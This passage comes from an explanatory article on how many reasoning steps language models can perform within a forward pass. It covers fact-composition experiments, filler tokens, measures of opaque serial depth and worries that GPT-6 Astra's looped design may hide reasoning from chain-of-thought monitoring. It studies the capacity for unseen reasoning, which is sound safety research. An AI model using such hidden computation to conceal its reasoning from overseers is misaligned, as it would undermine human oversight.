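| Invented | Invented | Separate training documents | Chance |
| Invented | Invented | The same training document | Above chance |
| Invented | Invented | The prompt | Above chance |
| Invented | Real | Added training for the first, original training for the second | About 20% correct |

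The model's success with facts from the same document seems to rely on a shortcut created by the experimental setup. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when Russ and the city of Showing appear in one document, the model can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ, without going through Hay. Adding details about Russ and Hay between the two facts made little difference. With facts about ten other couples in between, accuracy fell to chance, although the model still gave the right answers more probability than random ones. Real documents contain far more distracting material, so a model may often learn no usable link between two facts in the same long document.

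The mixed case, in which an invented fact leads to a real one, is the best evidence of real composition in these experiments. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created her favourite language or when it was released. No text outside the experiment connects her with those answers. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model got about 20% of the two-hop questions right, compared with almost none when both facts were invented. The researchers had no explanation for the difference. They used only Llama for this experiment and did not test chains that went from a real fact to an invented one.

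### Facts that a model has seen combined

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment on what a model needs to see in its original training. The researchers trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birthday, a university and an employer, as well as one friend and one enemy, so the researchers could ask when someone's friend was born.

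The researchers divided the people into two groups. The models read the biographies of both, but for one group, the exposed group, they also read texts that combined facts about two people. Some of these texts left out the bridge entity, as in "Zinedine's closest friend was born in June", and others named it, as in "Zinedine's closest friend, Thierry, was born in June". Friends and enemies always came from the same group, so nobody in the unexposed group appeared in a combined text. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about 75% of the exposed group and tested them on the rest of that group and on the unexposed group.

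The table shows some of the results for a model with the design of GPT-2 Small.

| Added training texts | Two-hop score, exposed people | Two-hop score, unexposed people | Single facts, unexposed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts only | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Combined facts, bridge entity left out | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Combined facts, bridge entity named | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as structured data | 76% | 1% | 82% |

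The two-hop score for unexposed people stayed at 1% or 2% in all nine conditions, even when the model could recall nearly all the single facts. A different architecture, modelled on Llama, gave the same result. Without the combined texts, increasing the model's size from 124 million to 774 million parameters also made no difference.

Even the 76% score may not reflect a general ability to combine facts. The combined texts covered everyone in the exposed group, including the people in the test, so the model could have learned some answers as facts about particular people. Karmim and colleagues suspect that it learned associations tied to individuals rather than a reusable method. The score on three-hop questions supports this suspicion because it never rose above 2%, whereas a model that had learned to follow one link after another should sometimes have managed a third.

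Training texts that spelled out the whole chain were almost useless on their own. In this small model, they did not create the shortcut expected from the usual reasoning about shared documents, even though they contained the first item and the answer close together. The model formed a useful association only when its training texts had the same gap as the test question.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that unwritten composition requires exposure to combined facts in the original training. The mixed experiment by Balesni and colleagues seems to contradict a strict version of this claim. Nothing in Llama's training data combined Nadia Hassan-Virtanen with the creator of Scala, but the model could sometimes connect them. Exposure may matter mainly for the bridge entity. Scala appeared in many contexts in Llama's training data, while the friends of the unexposed people in the 2026 experiment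 were no more familiar from combined texts than the people themselves. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

The conclusion is also uncertain for large models, because Karmim and colleagues used small networks, invented data and only two relationships between people. They argue that adding parameters cannot make up for missing training material, but they leave open whether a long natural document that mentions related facts could provide the necessary exposure.

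The study suggests that a hop count measured on well-known facts may not hold for everything the model knows. Chemical elements, US states and Nobel laureates appear in many texts that connect them with other things. A model may make three hops in a new question about them, without any memorised answer, and still be unable to do the same for a person or company it has read about only in isolation.

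### When a test undercounts

A tester who relied only on the main experiment with invented facts would have measured GPT-4o's capacity as less than two hops at any success rate above chance. Llama 3 8B had the same result, but it could answer a fifth of the questions when the second fact was real. Its failure on invented facts therefore reflected how it had learned those facts rather than a general limit on what a forward pass could do.

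Balesni and colleagues offer a possible explanation. A model that learns Russ is married to Hay learns to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born teaches it to use "Hay" as an input. The vector that makes the network write a name may not work for looking up a fact about that person. Writing the name down solves this problem by turning the output into an input. This hypothesis does not explain why the mixed chains worked.

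The direction in which a model learned a fact can matter too. A model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A, an effect known as the reversal curse. For example, it may correctly name a person's mother but be unable to name that mother's child. If a chain uses such a link backwards, the model will fail for a reason unrelated to the number of hops. A tester should therefore check each single fact in the direction the chain uses it.

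The mix of training examples may also matter. In earlier work with small models, which Balesni and colleagues discuss, success depended on the ratio of two-hop facts to single facts about each item. Their own training data had two single facts and one two-hop fact for each bridge entity, and they acknowledge that this fixed ratio may not have put enough pressure on the models to learn the skill.

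Tests on rare real facts have a similar weakness, because they measure fact retrieval and serial reasoning together. Opus 4.5's results with lookup tables in its prompt showed that a model may be able to make four dependent steps but have trouble retrieving facts from memory along the way. A test on obscure facts is fair for measuring what the model can do with obscure knowledge, but it will underestimate how many serial steps the network can perform.

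### Correcting for facts the model doesn't know

A raw score treats a model that cannot combine two facts in the same way as a model that never knew one of them. The fairest correction is to ask about every link separately, keep only the chains in which the model got all the links right, and calculate

*C* = (kept chains answered correctly) / (all kept chains).

This is the same idea as latent composability, which Balesni and colleagues used when they tested 19 models on real facts, with 1,500 questions per model. They required immediate answers for single facts as well as chains, so a model could not get credit for a fact it needed written reasoning to recall.

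Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 two-hop questions, with the following invented results.

| What the model knows | Questions | Two-hop answers correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 640 | 224 | 35% |
| One fact or neither | 360 | 36 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |

The raw score is 26%, and *C* is 35%. Dividing the raw score by the share of questions for which the model knew both facts would give 26 / 64, or about 41%. That figure is too high, because it credits the model for the 36 questions it got right without knowing both facts. The model must have guessed those answers or used a shortcut, unless the separate questions failed to reveal a fact it knew.

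Those 36 answers are also a rough guide to how often the model succeeds without composing anything. If the same 10% rate applies to the questions for which it knew both facts, the guessing formula from the previous section gives

(0.35 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.28.

At *r* = 30%, the model has a capacity of two hops by the 35% figure but not by the 28% figure. The 28% figure is probably fairer if the two groups of questions are similar. They may differ, because well-known items are more likely to have shortcuts, and then even 28% would be too high. Testing the model on shortened versions of the same questions, as Balesni and colleagues did, is a better check than using a rate from a different group.

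When a study reports only averages, the only option may be to divide the model's score by the estimated share of questions for which it knew both facts. In the mixed experiment, Llama knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If knowing one was independent of knowing the other, it knew both facts for about 64% of the questions, so its score of 20% corresponds to roughly 31% of the questions it had the knowledge to answer.

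The correction becomes more important as chains get longer. A model that can recall 90% of the links will have every link it needs for 81% of two-hop chains but only 66% of four-hop chains. Without the correction, its score would fall with length even if it combined four facts as well as two.

Comparing models is also difficult because each has learned a different set of facts. A weaker model may have learned only the famous ones, which are also the most likely to have shortcuts. If a tester calculates *C* separately for each model, the weaker one gets easier questions. The tester can avoid this by comparing the models only on chains where all of them have learned every link, and reporting how many questions are left.

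## Does parallel computation inflate the count?

Parallel computation can greatly inflate the count, depending on the task. A model that knows every link in a chain, but has no shortcut between the ends, may still do the work of *k* written steps in far fewer than *k* serial steps. Someone solving the problem on paper follows the chain from the first item to the last, but a network can work on the middle while it is still working on the beginning, if it can access the links separately.

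### Eight lookups in three rounds

Suppose a prompt contains eight lookup tables. The first matches colours with numbers, the second matches those numbers with animals, and each later table takes the previous table's outputs as its inputs. The model has to find where "red" leads after all eight. A written solution has eight steps, and each step after the first needs the result of the one before.

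A network could instead start by merging neighbouring tables. If the first table links red to 4 and blue to 7, and the second links 4 to cat and 7 to dog, the merged table links red to cat and blue to dog. The network can do this before it has identified which colour the question is about. At the same time, it can merge the third table with the fourth, the fifth with the sixth, and the seventh with the eighth.

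| Stage | Tables left | Original lookups in each |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 4 | 2 |
| After round 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After round 3 | 1 | 8 |

The last table gives the final answer for each colour, so the network only has to look up red. Merging *k* tables takes log₂ *k* rounds, rounded up, so 16 tables take four rounds and 1,000 take ten.

With ten entries in each table, merging takes 70 lookups in total (40 in the first round, 20 in the second and 10 in the third), while following the chain takes eight. A transformer can do the extra lookups in parallel because each entry has its own position in the prompt and every layer processes all the positions at once.

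The same method works for the shuffling problem from the first section, because two shuffles in a row can be combined into one. The limit described there applies when the number of layers is fixed but the list can be any length. With enough layers, a network could track five objects through 1,000 shuffles in about ten rounds.

### Depth that grows with the logarithm

*Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that transformers can use this kind of parallelism. It studies a task called *k*-hop induction heads, in which the model repeatedly looks back through a sequence of symbols. For example, the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a ends in a. The previous a is sixth and is followed by b, so the one-hop answer is b. The b before that one is fourth and is followed by c, so the two-hop answer is c.

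The definition makes each hop depend on the last. Even so, for any *k* there is a transformer that solves the task with

*L* = ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Eight hops need five layers and 16 hops need six.

Like a language model, the transformer in the proof lets each position use only what comes before it. It has one attention head per layer, and its vectors do not get longer as *k* grows. The numbers in those vectors need more digits for longer sequences, and the sequence must have at least as many positions as there are different symbols.

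The proof also assumes that the network can compute any function of the vector at a single position without using extra layers, so only the rounds in which positions exchange information count as layers. A real layer might not be able to do all the local computation that the proof assumes, and training might not find a suitable network even if one exists.

Sanford and colleagues therefore trained small transformers, with up to 5 million parameters, on sequences of 100 symbols. A four-layer model did well on tasks of up to four hops, a five-layer model up to eight and a six-layer model up to 16, as the formula predicts. The trained models' attention patterns resembled the construction in the proof.

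They found evidence that a much shallower network could not do the same job. If a well-known conjecture about parallel computing is correct, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log *k* for long chains and networks that are not too wide. The conjecture is that many computers with limited memory, working in parallel, cannot quickly tell one large ring of connected points from two rings half its size.

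A transformer with only one layer needs at least *k* written tokens to solve the *k*-hop task, unless it is extremely wide. The same problem can therefore take *k* written steps or about log₂ *k* layers inside a deeper network.

Later theoretical work extends the result. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) analyses a setting in which the model learns the method through training, with each new layer learning to join two chains into one twice as long. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), a network with *k* layers can look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead in a graph, which is 33 steps for eight layers and 65 for nine. Unlike in an ordinary language model, each position in that network can also attend to later positions.

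Training does not always produce such an efficient network. In Yao, Du and colleagues' (2025) experiments with small models, the number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops.

### A perfect score on ten hops

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on lookups of up to ten hops does not show that it made ten serial steps. Merging ten tables takes only four rounds, and a chain of ten hops in the induction-heads task needs only five layers. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 might have needed only two rounds of merging to answer the four-hop questions with tables in its prompt.

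The score also does not show that Astra took the parallel route. Its layers run more than once per token, so it may have had enough depth to follow ten simple matches in order. Longer chains would help distinguish the two explanations. A network that follows one hop per layer must fail once the chain has more hops than the network has layers to run, but a network that doubles its reach with every layer could follow much longer chains.

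Merging is harder when the facts come from memory. In the question about a literature laureate's birthday, an element's atomic number determines the year of the prize. To prepare the later links in advance, the network would have to recall the winner for every possible year and then each winner's birthday, without a table in the prompt that has a position for each winner. It could perhaps do this for a handful of candidates, but for a hundred it probably has to find the atomic number first. Chains of remembered facts therefore probably need nearly as many serial steps as they have hops, unless there is a shortcut.

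### Adding facts instead of chaining them

Greenblatt tested the difference between parallel and serial recall by asking models to add the answers to several unrelated questions. One example is the age at which Rosalind Franklin died plus the number of crusades to the Holy Land, and other problems have up to ten parts. A network can recall all the facts at once because none depends on another.

Writing out a sum of five facts takes five recalls and four additions, or nine steps. The longest chain of dependent steps is only four, because the network can recall all five facts in one round and add the numbers in three more. A five-hop question takes only five written steps, but each depends on the one before, so a model limited mainly by depth should find the sum easier.

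Models were better at adding *N* facts than at following a chain of *N*, but by less than Greenblatt had expected. Although he had not written down a prediction, he recalled expecting them to get about half of the five-part sums right, and they got fewer than that. Gaps in knowledge are unlikely to be the main reason, because a model that recalls single facts 99% of the time would recall all five about 95% of the time.

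Parallel recall has a clearer advantage on questions like Gao's. When the models had to use the sum of two facts to look up a chemical element, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by more than half and Opus 4.5's by more than nine-tenths. Most of the difficulty therefore came from one extra lookup that depended on the sum, although the two sets of questions used slightly different facts.

Parallel steps are less demanding than serial ones in these tests, but they still add some difficulty because the network has to keep several numbers separate and combine them before it answers. The number of facts a model can add therefore mostly measures how much it can handle at once, and to a small extent how many serial steps it can do.

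### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens give a model more parallel computation. In an ordinary transformer, counting from 1 to 300 after the question adds at least 300 positions, and the network computes a vector at each one. Every position still passes through the same number of layers, and results from later layers still cannot feed into earlier layers, so the longest possible chain of steps stays the same.

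Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, worked out what this extra width can achieve. They analysed a slightly idealised transformer that has a fixed number of layers and receives blank tokens after its input. If the number of blanks grows no faster than some power of the input length, the transformer can solve every problem in TC⁰, the class of highly parallel problems from the first section, and no others. Repeating a block of layers adds depth, which can take the transformer past this limit only if the number of repetitions grows with the input.

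The extra positions are most obviously useful for checking many possibilities at once. To check whether any three numbers in a list of 20 meet some condition, a network could assign one position to each of the 8,000 ordered combinations and test them all in parallel. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers on problems of this general kind. The models failed without filler but could learn to solve the problems perfectly with it. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) notes that a written chain of thought is more powerful than filler.

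Repeating the question also adds positions, and it may also help because every word in the second copy can use the whole question, while words in the first copy can use only what comes before them. Merrill and Sabharwal proved something similar for blank tokens. With enough blanks, a network in which each token can use only earlier tokens can reproduce the results of one that uses tokens in both directions, with the same number of layers. For a five-layer network and a 100-token question, their construction uses 500 blanks.

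### How much filler helps

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that many recent models answer more accurately when given filler tokens or repeats of the problem, even without special training. Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51% on 907 mostly easy competition problems, whether he added a count to 300 or gave the problem five times. Strings of dots and placeholder Latin worked about as well as counting. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model with a measurable benefit. The table adds results from his tests of remembered facts and from the September 2026 tests of Astra.

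| Model | Task | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two hops from memory | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three hops from memory | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Two hops from memory | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Three hops from memory | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic with 5–7 operations | 47% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | Arithmetic with 5–7 operations | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Competition mathematics | 77% | About 90% |

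Astra gained about 12 points from a count to 500, and slightly less from a count to 1,000. Filler can also lower scores. A count to ten lowered Astra's score on a strategic reasoning test by 14 points, and a count to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53% to 32%. Repeating the arithmetic problem ten times raised Gemini's score to 68%.

If capacity is defined at a 50% success rate, Gemini 3 Pro has a capacity of two hops with filler and less than two without it. The number of layers is the same in both conditions, so the increase cannot come from greater depth. Gemini already had enough layers to make two hops, but it often failed to make them without filler. A tester who reports a hop count should also report how much filler the prompt contained.

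It is less clear why extra width helps with problems that look serial. Greenblatt did not choose his mathematics problems to be easy to split up, and he thinks mathematics is especially serial compared with other intellectual work. But his problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and he could not rule out that filler helps only with the arithmetic.

Some of the benefit may not come from extra work on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried 17 kinds of filler. With Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, every kind helped with counting the variables in a piece of code, none helped with multi-step arithmetic, and the results for multiplication depended on the kind. In one multiplication test, they prevented the filler positions from using any earlier text, including the numbers the model had to multiply, and accuracy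 still improved. The researchers suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention or moved the answer to a different position.

### Reading the filler positions

In other tasks, the filler positions do hold parts of the solution. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, July 2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add two numbers recalled from memory, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. At each layer, the researchers converted the vectors at the filler positions into word probabilities and looked for the numbers that the model should be using.

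In DeepSeek V3, the first number was clearest at the first few filler positions and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them. A similar failure could explain why Greenblatt's models did worse than he expected on long sums.

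To test whether the model used these numbers, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that differed in one remembered fact. They copied the stored results at the filler positions from the first question into the second. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of answers to the second, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The model's answer therefore depended partly on the filler positions and partly on other information.

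Another task gives better evidence about serial steps. In a shortened version of one example, *x* = 51, *y* = 2*x* − 21, and the goal is to find 3*y* − 79. Following the equations in order produces 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. A network could also merge the steps into 6*x* − 142, without needing the value 81.

DeepSeek V3 seems to take the serial route at least some of the time. Without filler, the values in the chain appeared in order through the layers at the answer position, in a single pass. With 25 dots as filler, they appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread across the filler positions. In a larger test, filler raised accuracy from 31% to as much as 61%. Copying the filler results from a question with a different *y* again pushed the model towards that question's answer. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the place where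 the model wrote it.

This pattern suggests that filler gives the usual layer-by-layer computation more room, rather than acting as a hidden written solution. Brauer and colleagues caution that their comparison with written reasoning is a visual summary of one task. They also chose tasks whose intermediate results are single names or numbers. An automatic procedure that used only the network's internal vectors recovered these values 82–94% of the time when another language model picked the most likely candidates. Without the second model, the values were among the top two candidates 35–85% of the time.

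### Do bridge entities appear in order?

If a network follows a chain of facts one hop at a time, each bridge entity should appear in an earlier layer than the next. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026) on questions with two to four hops, using two small open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly and whose individual facts it knew.

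They took a vector from one layer and inserted it into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe an item. If the description named a bridge entity or the answer, they counted that name as readable from the vector. The table shows the average earliest layer at which names were readable in Llama 3, both at the end of the starting item's name and at the end of the question.

| Hops | First bridge entity, at the starting item | Final answer, at the end of the question |
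|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the final answer, as expected. But in four-hop questions, the final answer became readable before even the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. It became more common as the number of hops increased. Earlier studies may have missed it because they mostly used two-hop questions.

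Their explanation is that the early layers recall many associated facts at once, including some from late in the chain, and deeper attention layers then select the answer. On this account, facts relevant to the fourth hop can be available before the network completes the first. This differs from the pairwise merging described above because the network need not combine the links at all. An early answer could also be just a good guess from the wording of the question, even when the network knows all the single facts.

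An answer can also be readable without having much influence. When the researchers disrupted the early layers at the end of the question, GPT-J became much less confident in the correct answer, especially on longer chains. Llama 3 depended much more on the starting item. So Llama 3, the stronger model, may have had an early guess available but still relied mainly on information that came through the chain. The samples were also uneven, with only 42 correct four-hop questions from GPT-J and 275 from Llama 3. Whether much larger models behave the same way remains open.

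### Serial work and total work

A count of written steps measures serial work when the network cannot usefully start a step until it has the previous step's result. The count is closer to measuring total work when the steps are independent or the network can merge them in advance. The following comparison assumes eight lookups or eight facts and no shortcuts.

| Task | Written steps | Fewest dependent rounds |
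|---|---|---|
| Follow eight tables in the prompt | 8 | 3, then reading the answer |
| Add eight remembered facts | 15 | 4 |
| Follow eight remembered facts | 8 | Probably close to 8 |

The last row is an estimate rather than a proven limit. It assumes there are too many possible bridge entities for the network to consider them all. A chain through one of four seasons leaves much more room for parallel work than a chain through one of 100 years. Testers who want to measure serial work should therefore use links with many possible values and, where they can, check inside the network for the intermediate results.

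Some steps are hard to merge even when the rule is in the prompt. If each step scrambles a 50-digit number, the network cannot prepare an output for every possible input. A particular rule may have a mathematical shortcut, as the two equations did. But computer scientists generally believe, though they have not proved, that some step-by-step problems have no fast parallel solution.

For tasks that do allow merging, a model that can manage *k* hops may be using anywhere from about log₂ *k* rounds to *k* serial steps. Astra's ten hops with tables in the prompt could take as few as four rounds. Subramani's estimate of four to five hops from memory is less precise and comes from far fewer questions, but it may be the better evidence of how many dependent steps Astra can make.

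## How many layers does a step cost?

In small models trained to chain facts, each extra hop takes about one layer. Large models seem to use many more layers per hop, and nobody has found a way to calculate a model's hop count from its design alone. Depth limits the serial work in a forward pass, but for current models that limit is thousands of elementary operations, while the best estimate for chains of remembered facts is four or five hops.

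### One layer per hop

The clearest measurement comes from *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, by Yao, Du and colleagues (2025). The researchers invented groups of people linked by relations such as "teacher" and "instructor". They trained networks from scratch on all the single facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on a sample of questions that chained two, three or four facts together, then tested the networks on questions they had held back. Every answer was a single token, so the network had to work it out in one pass.

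In one experiment, with 250 people and 10 relations, they varied the number of layers.

| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

At a success rate of 90%, two hops need three layers, three hops need four and four hops need five. At 50%, three layers are enough for three hops and four layers for four hops. Yao and his co-authors call this test preliminary. The four-hop networks were also trained on four times as many questions as the three-hop networks, which may be why two layers did better on four hops than on three.

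To see how a 12-layer network solved the four-hop questions, the researchers replaced its vector at one layer with the vector from a question that differed in only one person along the chain. Changing the first person mattered most in the first layer and had little effect in higher layers. Changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and changing later people mattered in later layers. The network therefore looked up one person after another as the vectors moved through the layers.

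Extra hops increase the training data needed far more than the number of layers needed. With 500 people and 20 relations, a 12-layer network learned two-hop questions from 20,000 examples. The smallest amount that worked, among those Yao and colleagues tried, was 200,000 examples for three hops and 2 million for four. With half as many examples, the network answered only 5% of three-hop questions and 6% of four-hop questions correctly. They describe this growth in data as exponential, although three chain lengths are few points for fitting a curve.

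The main cause seems to be the number of ways to combine relations, which is 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 examples were enough for four-hop questions. Teaching the network shorter chains first also cut the number of four-hop examples needed from 2 million to 100,000.

The researchers also prove that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops for some sets of relations. If a network has *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers, *H* attention heads and *p* bits per number, a chain of *k* hops requires

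*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*).

The proof assumes that the starting person does not affect where the network attends. Even then, the requirement is very weak. GPT-2 Small has vectors of 768 numbers and 12 heads, so with 16-bit numbers the denominator is about 1.2 million. The formula would not require a second layer until the chain was more than a million hops long. Training therefore produced the one-layer-per-hop pattern in these experiments, and the theorem does not explain it.

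### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The proof that a network can follow *k* links in about log₂ *k* layers concerns links given in the prompt, so it doesn't conflict with this result. Attention can search the prompt in any layer, so a network can start the next lookup in the next layer or combine several links in advance.

Facts learned in training are available only in the layers that store them, so the network has to identify the right name before it reaches those layers. The experiment made this unusually easy. Its invented people came in five groups, each relation led from one group to the next, and every question started in the first group, so a given fact was always needed at the same hop. The network could therefore store it once, in a suitable layer. A real-world fact can be needed at different hops in different questions. The fact that John Lennon's spouse was Yoko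 Ono is the second hop in the question about "Imagine" but the first in a question about where Lennon's spouse was born. A network that stores this fact in only one layer may answer one of these questions but not the other.

### Counting operations between readable tokens

A layer in one network may do several times as much serial work as a layer in another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth in terms of elementary operations rather than layers. Each gate in their circuits either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number.

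They illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by four weights at the same time and applies a function to each result, which takes two sequential operations. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the function, which takes four. The output layer multiplies and then adds in two rounds, which takes three, so the total depth is nine.

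The definition limits the size of the circuit because otherwise a giant table of the right output for every possible input could compute almost anything with a shallow circuit. Opaque serial depth covers only the computation between one readable point and the next, which in an ordinary transformer is a single forward pass. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the calculated limits on this depth range from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

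A developer who wanted to lower this number could declare that some internal state was readable. Sheffield and his co-authors, writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set a stricter rule, under which a point counts only if the model first learned to produce human-readable material there, such as text or code. The developer also must not add tokens that have no human meaning or alter the model so that its tokens carry another kind of data. Later training does not disqualify a point, even if it makes the chain of thought hard to follow in practice.

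For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17),

where the width is the number of entries in each vector, the context length is the number of tokens the model can take in, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from combining many numbers in pairs. Adding 8,192 numbers takes 13 rounds, for example, and attention over 131,072 tokens takes 17.

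A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context length of 131,072 therefore has a depth of about

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160.

Doubling the context length would raise this to only 5,220, and doubling the width to only 5,400. Doubling the number of layers, or running the same 60 layers twice, would raise it to 10,320. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and its researchers would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

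### Thousands of operations, a handful of hops

If the 60-layer model could make five hops, each one would use 12 layers, or about 1,000 operations. The five-layer networks that Yao and his co-authors trained made four hops with 95% accuracy. By the same approximation, those networks perform about 335 operations in total, or about 84 per hop. A hop can therefore take far fewer operations than the figures for large models suggest, so dividing a model's depth by its number of hops does not measure how many operations a hop needs.

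Most of the operations are small parts of one larger step. In the 60-layer example, 69 of the 86 operations in each layer are rounds of combining numbers in pairs. A layer may need all of them to compare one name with the entries in a table and read out a match, which someone writing out the solution would count as a single step.

The calculation also gives only an upper limit. A shallower circuit might compute the same function, but finding the shallowest one is impractical. The longest path through a network also may not carry any reasoning. A general-purpose model has to interpret the question and choose the form of its answer as well as look up facts, and its training may never have rewarded it for using all its layers on one chain.

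Some models have a high depth largely because of design features unrelated to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, has a high depth because it performs some long sequences of very small calculations. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in its own definition of depth.

Estimates also depend on what counts as an operation. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post written just before GPT-6 Astra's release, cites researcher Fabien Roger's estimate that GPT-3's forward pass involves about 400 serial operations, or about four for each of its 96 layers. With GPT-3's published width of 12,288 and context length of 2,048, the Redwood approximation gives 8,064 for the same network, about 20 times as many.

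### How deep is GPT-6 Astra?

Astra is a useful test of whether a model's depth predicts how many hops it makes, because it reportedly has an unusual design and made about twice as many hops as GPT-5.6 Sol in Subramani's tests.

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka illustrates looped transformers with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice for each token. The model does about as much computation as an ordinary 44-layer model but needs about half the memory for its layers' weights, because both passes use the same weights.

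The evidence that Astra works this way comes from the press. Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) dates the original report, by the technology publication The Information, to 1 September 2026. Raschka notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed the design, though he thinks it is highly likely. Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (2026) comes closer to confirming it. Kahn paraphrases OpenAI researchers as saying that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, but none of his direct quotations mentions looping.

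OpenAI's only public statement about depth comes from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that the depth of the computation graph for its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Nobody outside the company has been able to check this, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the dispute, uses 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra, but these numbers are made up for illustration. The post on Astra's architecture estimates three to four loops, but this is a guess.

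If GPT-4 had a depth of 5,160, Pachocki's statement would allow Astra's to be anywhere from 2,580 to 10,320. If Sol, Astra's predecessor, also counts as a present frontier model, the two could have the same depth, or Astra could be four times as deep, with Sol at half of GPT-4's depth and Astra at double.

Ryan Greenblatt also objected that the statement would still be true if Astra had an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI had set low for now, as quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* Such models exist. The developers of Huginn, an experimental model, chose the number of loops at random during training, from one to 64, and could then choose how many to use when the model answered questions, according to The Decoder's *Huginn*. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, worried that OpenAI could massively increase Astra's looping, Infobae reported.

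Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass through the layers improved their model only slightly and made training slower and less stable. A 32-layer stack that runs twice has the same depth as 64 separate layers, so a developer could also have reached Astra's depth with an ordinary transformer.

### Why Astra makes more hops

Looping could give the model a second chance to retrieve a fact. If the model identifies Lennon in its 20th block of layers but stores his spouse's name in the 10th, it can retrieve the name when the vectors go through the 10th block again.

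If the network stores each fact in one randomly chosen layer, the probability that a chain of *k* facts is in the right order for a single pass is 1/*k*!, or 1 in 24 for four facts. A second pass lets the network go back to an earlier layer once, which raises the probability to (2^*k* − *k*)/*k*!.

| Hops | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% | 100% |
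| 4 | 4% | 50% | 96% |
| 5 | 1% | 23% | 78% |

At a success rate of 50%, a second pass raises the capacity from two hops to four. This is close to the difference between Subramani's estimates for Sol and Astra, but the match may be a coincidence, because real networks are not this simple. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro scored above the figures for one pass on both two and three hops, which could happen if a network stores some facts in more than one place. Storing facts in the right order is also not always enough for a model to combine them. Balesni and colleagues placed invented facts in suitable layers, and their model still failed to do so.

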